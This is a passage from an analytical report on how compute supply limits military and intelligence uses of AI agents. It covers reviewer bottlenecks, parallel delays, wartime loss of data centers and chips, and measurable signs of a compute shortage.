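| Three times the reviewers, 20 times the copies | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

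At first, compute is the only limit, so hiring reviewers would not raise output. Quadrupling the number of copies quadruples output, but further copies only lengthen the reviewers' queue. If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the agency reaches that point after ln(4) ÷ ln(3.4) = 1.1 years without any reallocation. A forecaster who compared the agency's 500 drafts with the 6,000 it could use would predict a two-year delay and miss that reviewers would become the limit about halfway through.

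The agency could let copies of the model check each other's work, so that people review only the doubtful cases. Extra compute would then add reviewing capacity, to the extent that the agency trusts the results. The limit on material is harder to get around, because models can only read messages that someone has intercepted.

Li and Bye ask whether the whole economy will have work for the hundreds of millions of agents that new chips could run. A military can find work for many of them, but that work would probably be less valuable than what the first few thousand do.

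#### Delays that run side by side

When an agency can prepare chips, buildings and staff at the same time, the delays don't add up:

**total delay = the longest of (compute delay, building delay, staffing delay)**

Suppose an agency builds a secure data hall in two years and, in parallel, recruits and clears reviewers in 18 months. If the compute delay is 1.8 years, full operations start after two years, and more chips would not bring that date forward. If the compute delay is 3.8 years, enough chips would bring the start forward by 1.8 years. The American spy agencies that lacked suitable racks in 2026 needed both chips and halls able to power them, so money for chips alone would not have helped everywhere.

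Weapons programmes are different because much of the work happens in sequence. If engineers can't start a missile's detailed design until they can run enough copies of the AI, a six-month wait for chips can push back the tests and the production line by six months. The wait adds no delay to production if the factory will be busy with another missile until a year after production was due to start.

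### War and the supply of compute

All these estimates of delay assume that chips keep arriving and that nobody destroys the ones already in use. The second assumption failed in March 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the Gulf at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. Ma reports that David Deptula, the retired general who warned of a computing shortfall, took the attack as proof that data centers are an extension of national power.

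The damage caused outages for customers in the Gulf but had little visible effect on the 38-day American campaign, in which AI helped choose targets. A company or ministry in the Gulf cannot use computing capacity in Virginia if it must keep its data in the country or has lost its connection.

The formula for developers' lost research time also applies to a country that loses chips to an attack. At 3.4-fold growth a year, losing 10 percent of its chips delays the country by about a month, and losing half delays it by about seven months. A few successful strikes would therefore give an attacker little lasting advantage, as long as the victim could keep buying chips. However, the attacker might still gain a great deal from a strike timed to the first days of an offensive.

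Fighting or a blockade could also cut off new chips, most of which depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Hardware growth would then end, and only better software could increase capacity. If software improvements tripled capacity each year, a tenfold shortage would last 2.1 years. The United States would lose more of its expected growth than China, which already gets few of these chips.

War changes the need for copies as well:

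**f in war = f in peace × share of chips that survives × rise in the military's share ÷ rise in need**

Suppose a military can run 80 percent of the AI copies it wants in peacetime. If war quadruples the number it wants and destroys 30 percent of its chips, the share it can run, f, falls to 0.8 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 14 percent. At the peacetime growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, f would take 19 months to reach 100 percent. Capacity would grow only 14 percent over a 38-day campaign, so in a short war a state would rely almost entirely on the chips it had at the start. If the government moves enough civilian chips to raise the military's share fivefold, f rises to 70 percent. In this example, reallocation makes far more difference than the enemy's strikes, provided the civilian sites can run the military's models and protect its classified data.

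Work that needs few racks is hard to stop by bombing. A state could put the four racks needed for a year of cyber attacks in a bunker and keep four more elsewhere. It can't easily hide the 11,600 racks needed to study every intercept closely, since they would draw about 1,700 megawatts before cooling.

### Signs that compute is the limit

Whether a military is short of compute is something its own staff could find out by changing the supply and watching what happens. A useful measure is:

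**response = percentage rise in finished work ÷ percentage rise in racks**

If an agency adds 50 percent more racks and completes 45 percent more assessments, the response is 0.9, and compute is close to being the only limit. If it completes 5 percent more, the response is 0.1, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Other evidence can point the same way:

| Where to look | Compute is probably the limit if | Something else is probably the limit if |
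|---|---|---|
| Government networks at busy hours | Users face queues or quotas, or use small models for work that needs large ones | Racks stand idle even in a crisis |
| Backlogs | Raw material waits for a model to read it | Finished output waits for a person to read it |
| Budgets | Ministries pay extra for immediate or guaranteed capacity | Money for computing goes unspent while requests for staff, testing or munitions grow |
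| A new model's release | Offices with suitable racks use it months before offices without them | Start dates follow contracts and approvals |
| Two states with the same open model | The one with more chips gains sooner | Both gain at about the same pace |
| Loss of a data center | Commanders cancel or postpone work | They move to other sites and carry on |

Any of these signs can mislead. Anthropic's lower quotas at peak hours show that commercial capacity is tight at those times, but not that a secret network has the same problem. Idle racks may be old ones that can't run the model people want, or a reserve for emergencies. An agency may have no backlog because its officers have stopped making requests they know it can't fill.

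Token counts are the easiest figures to collect but among the least useful. According to Epoch AI, the list-price value of OpenAI researchers' coding agent use has recently doubled about every month. Their demand can evidently grow much faster than the world's supply of chips, but the figure doesn't show how much more research they finish. A defence ministry that reports a tenfold rise in tokens could have read ten times as many intercepts, or it could have checked the same intercepts ten times without changing the results.
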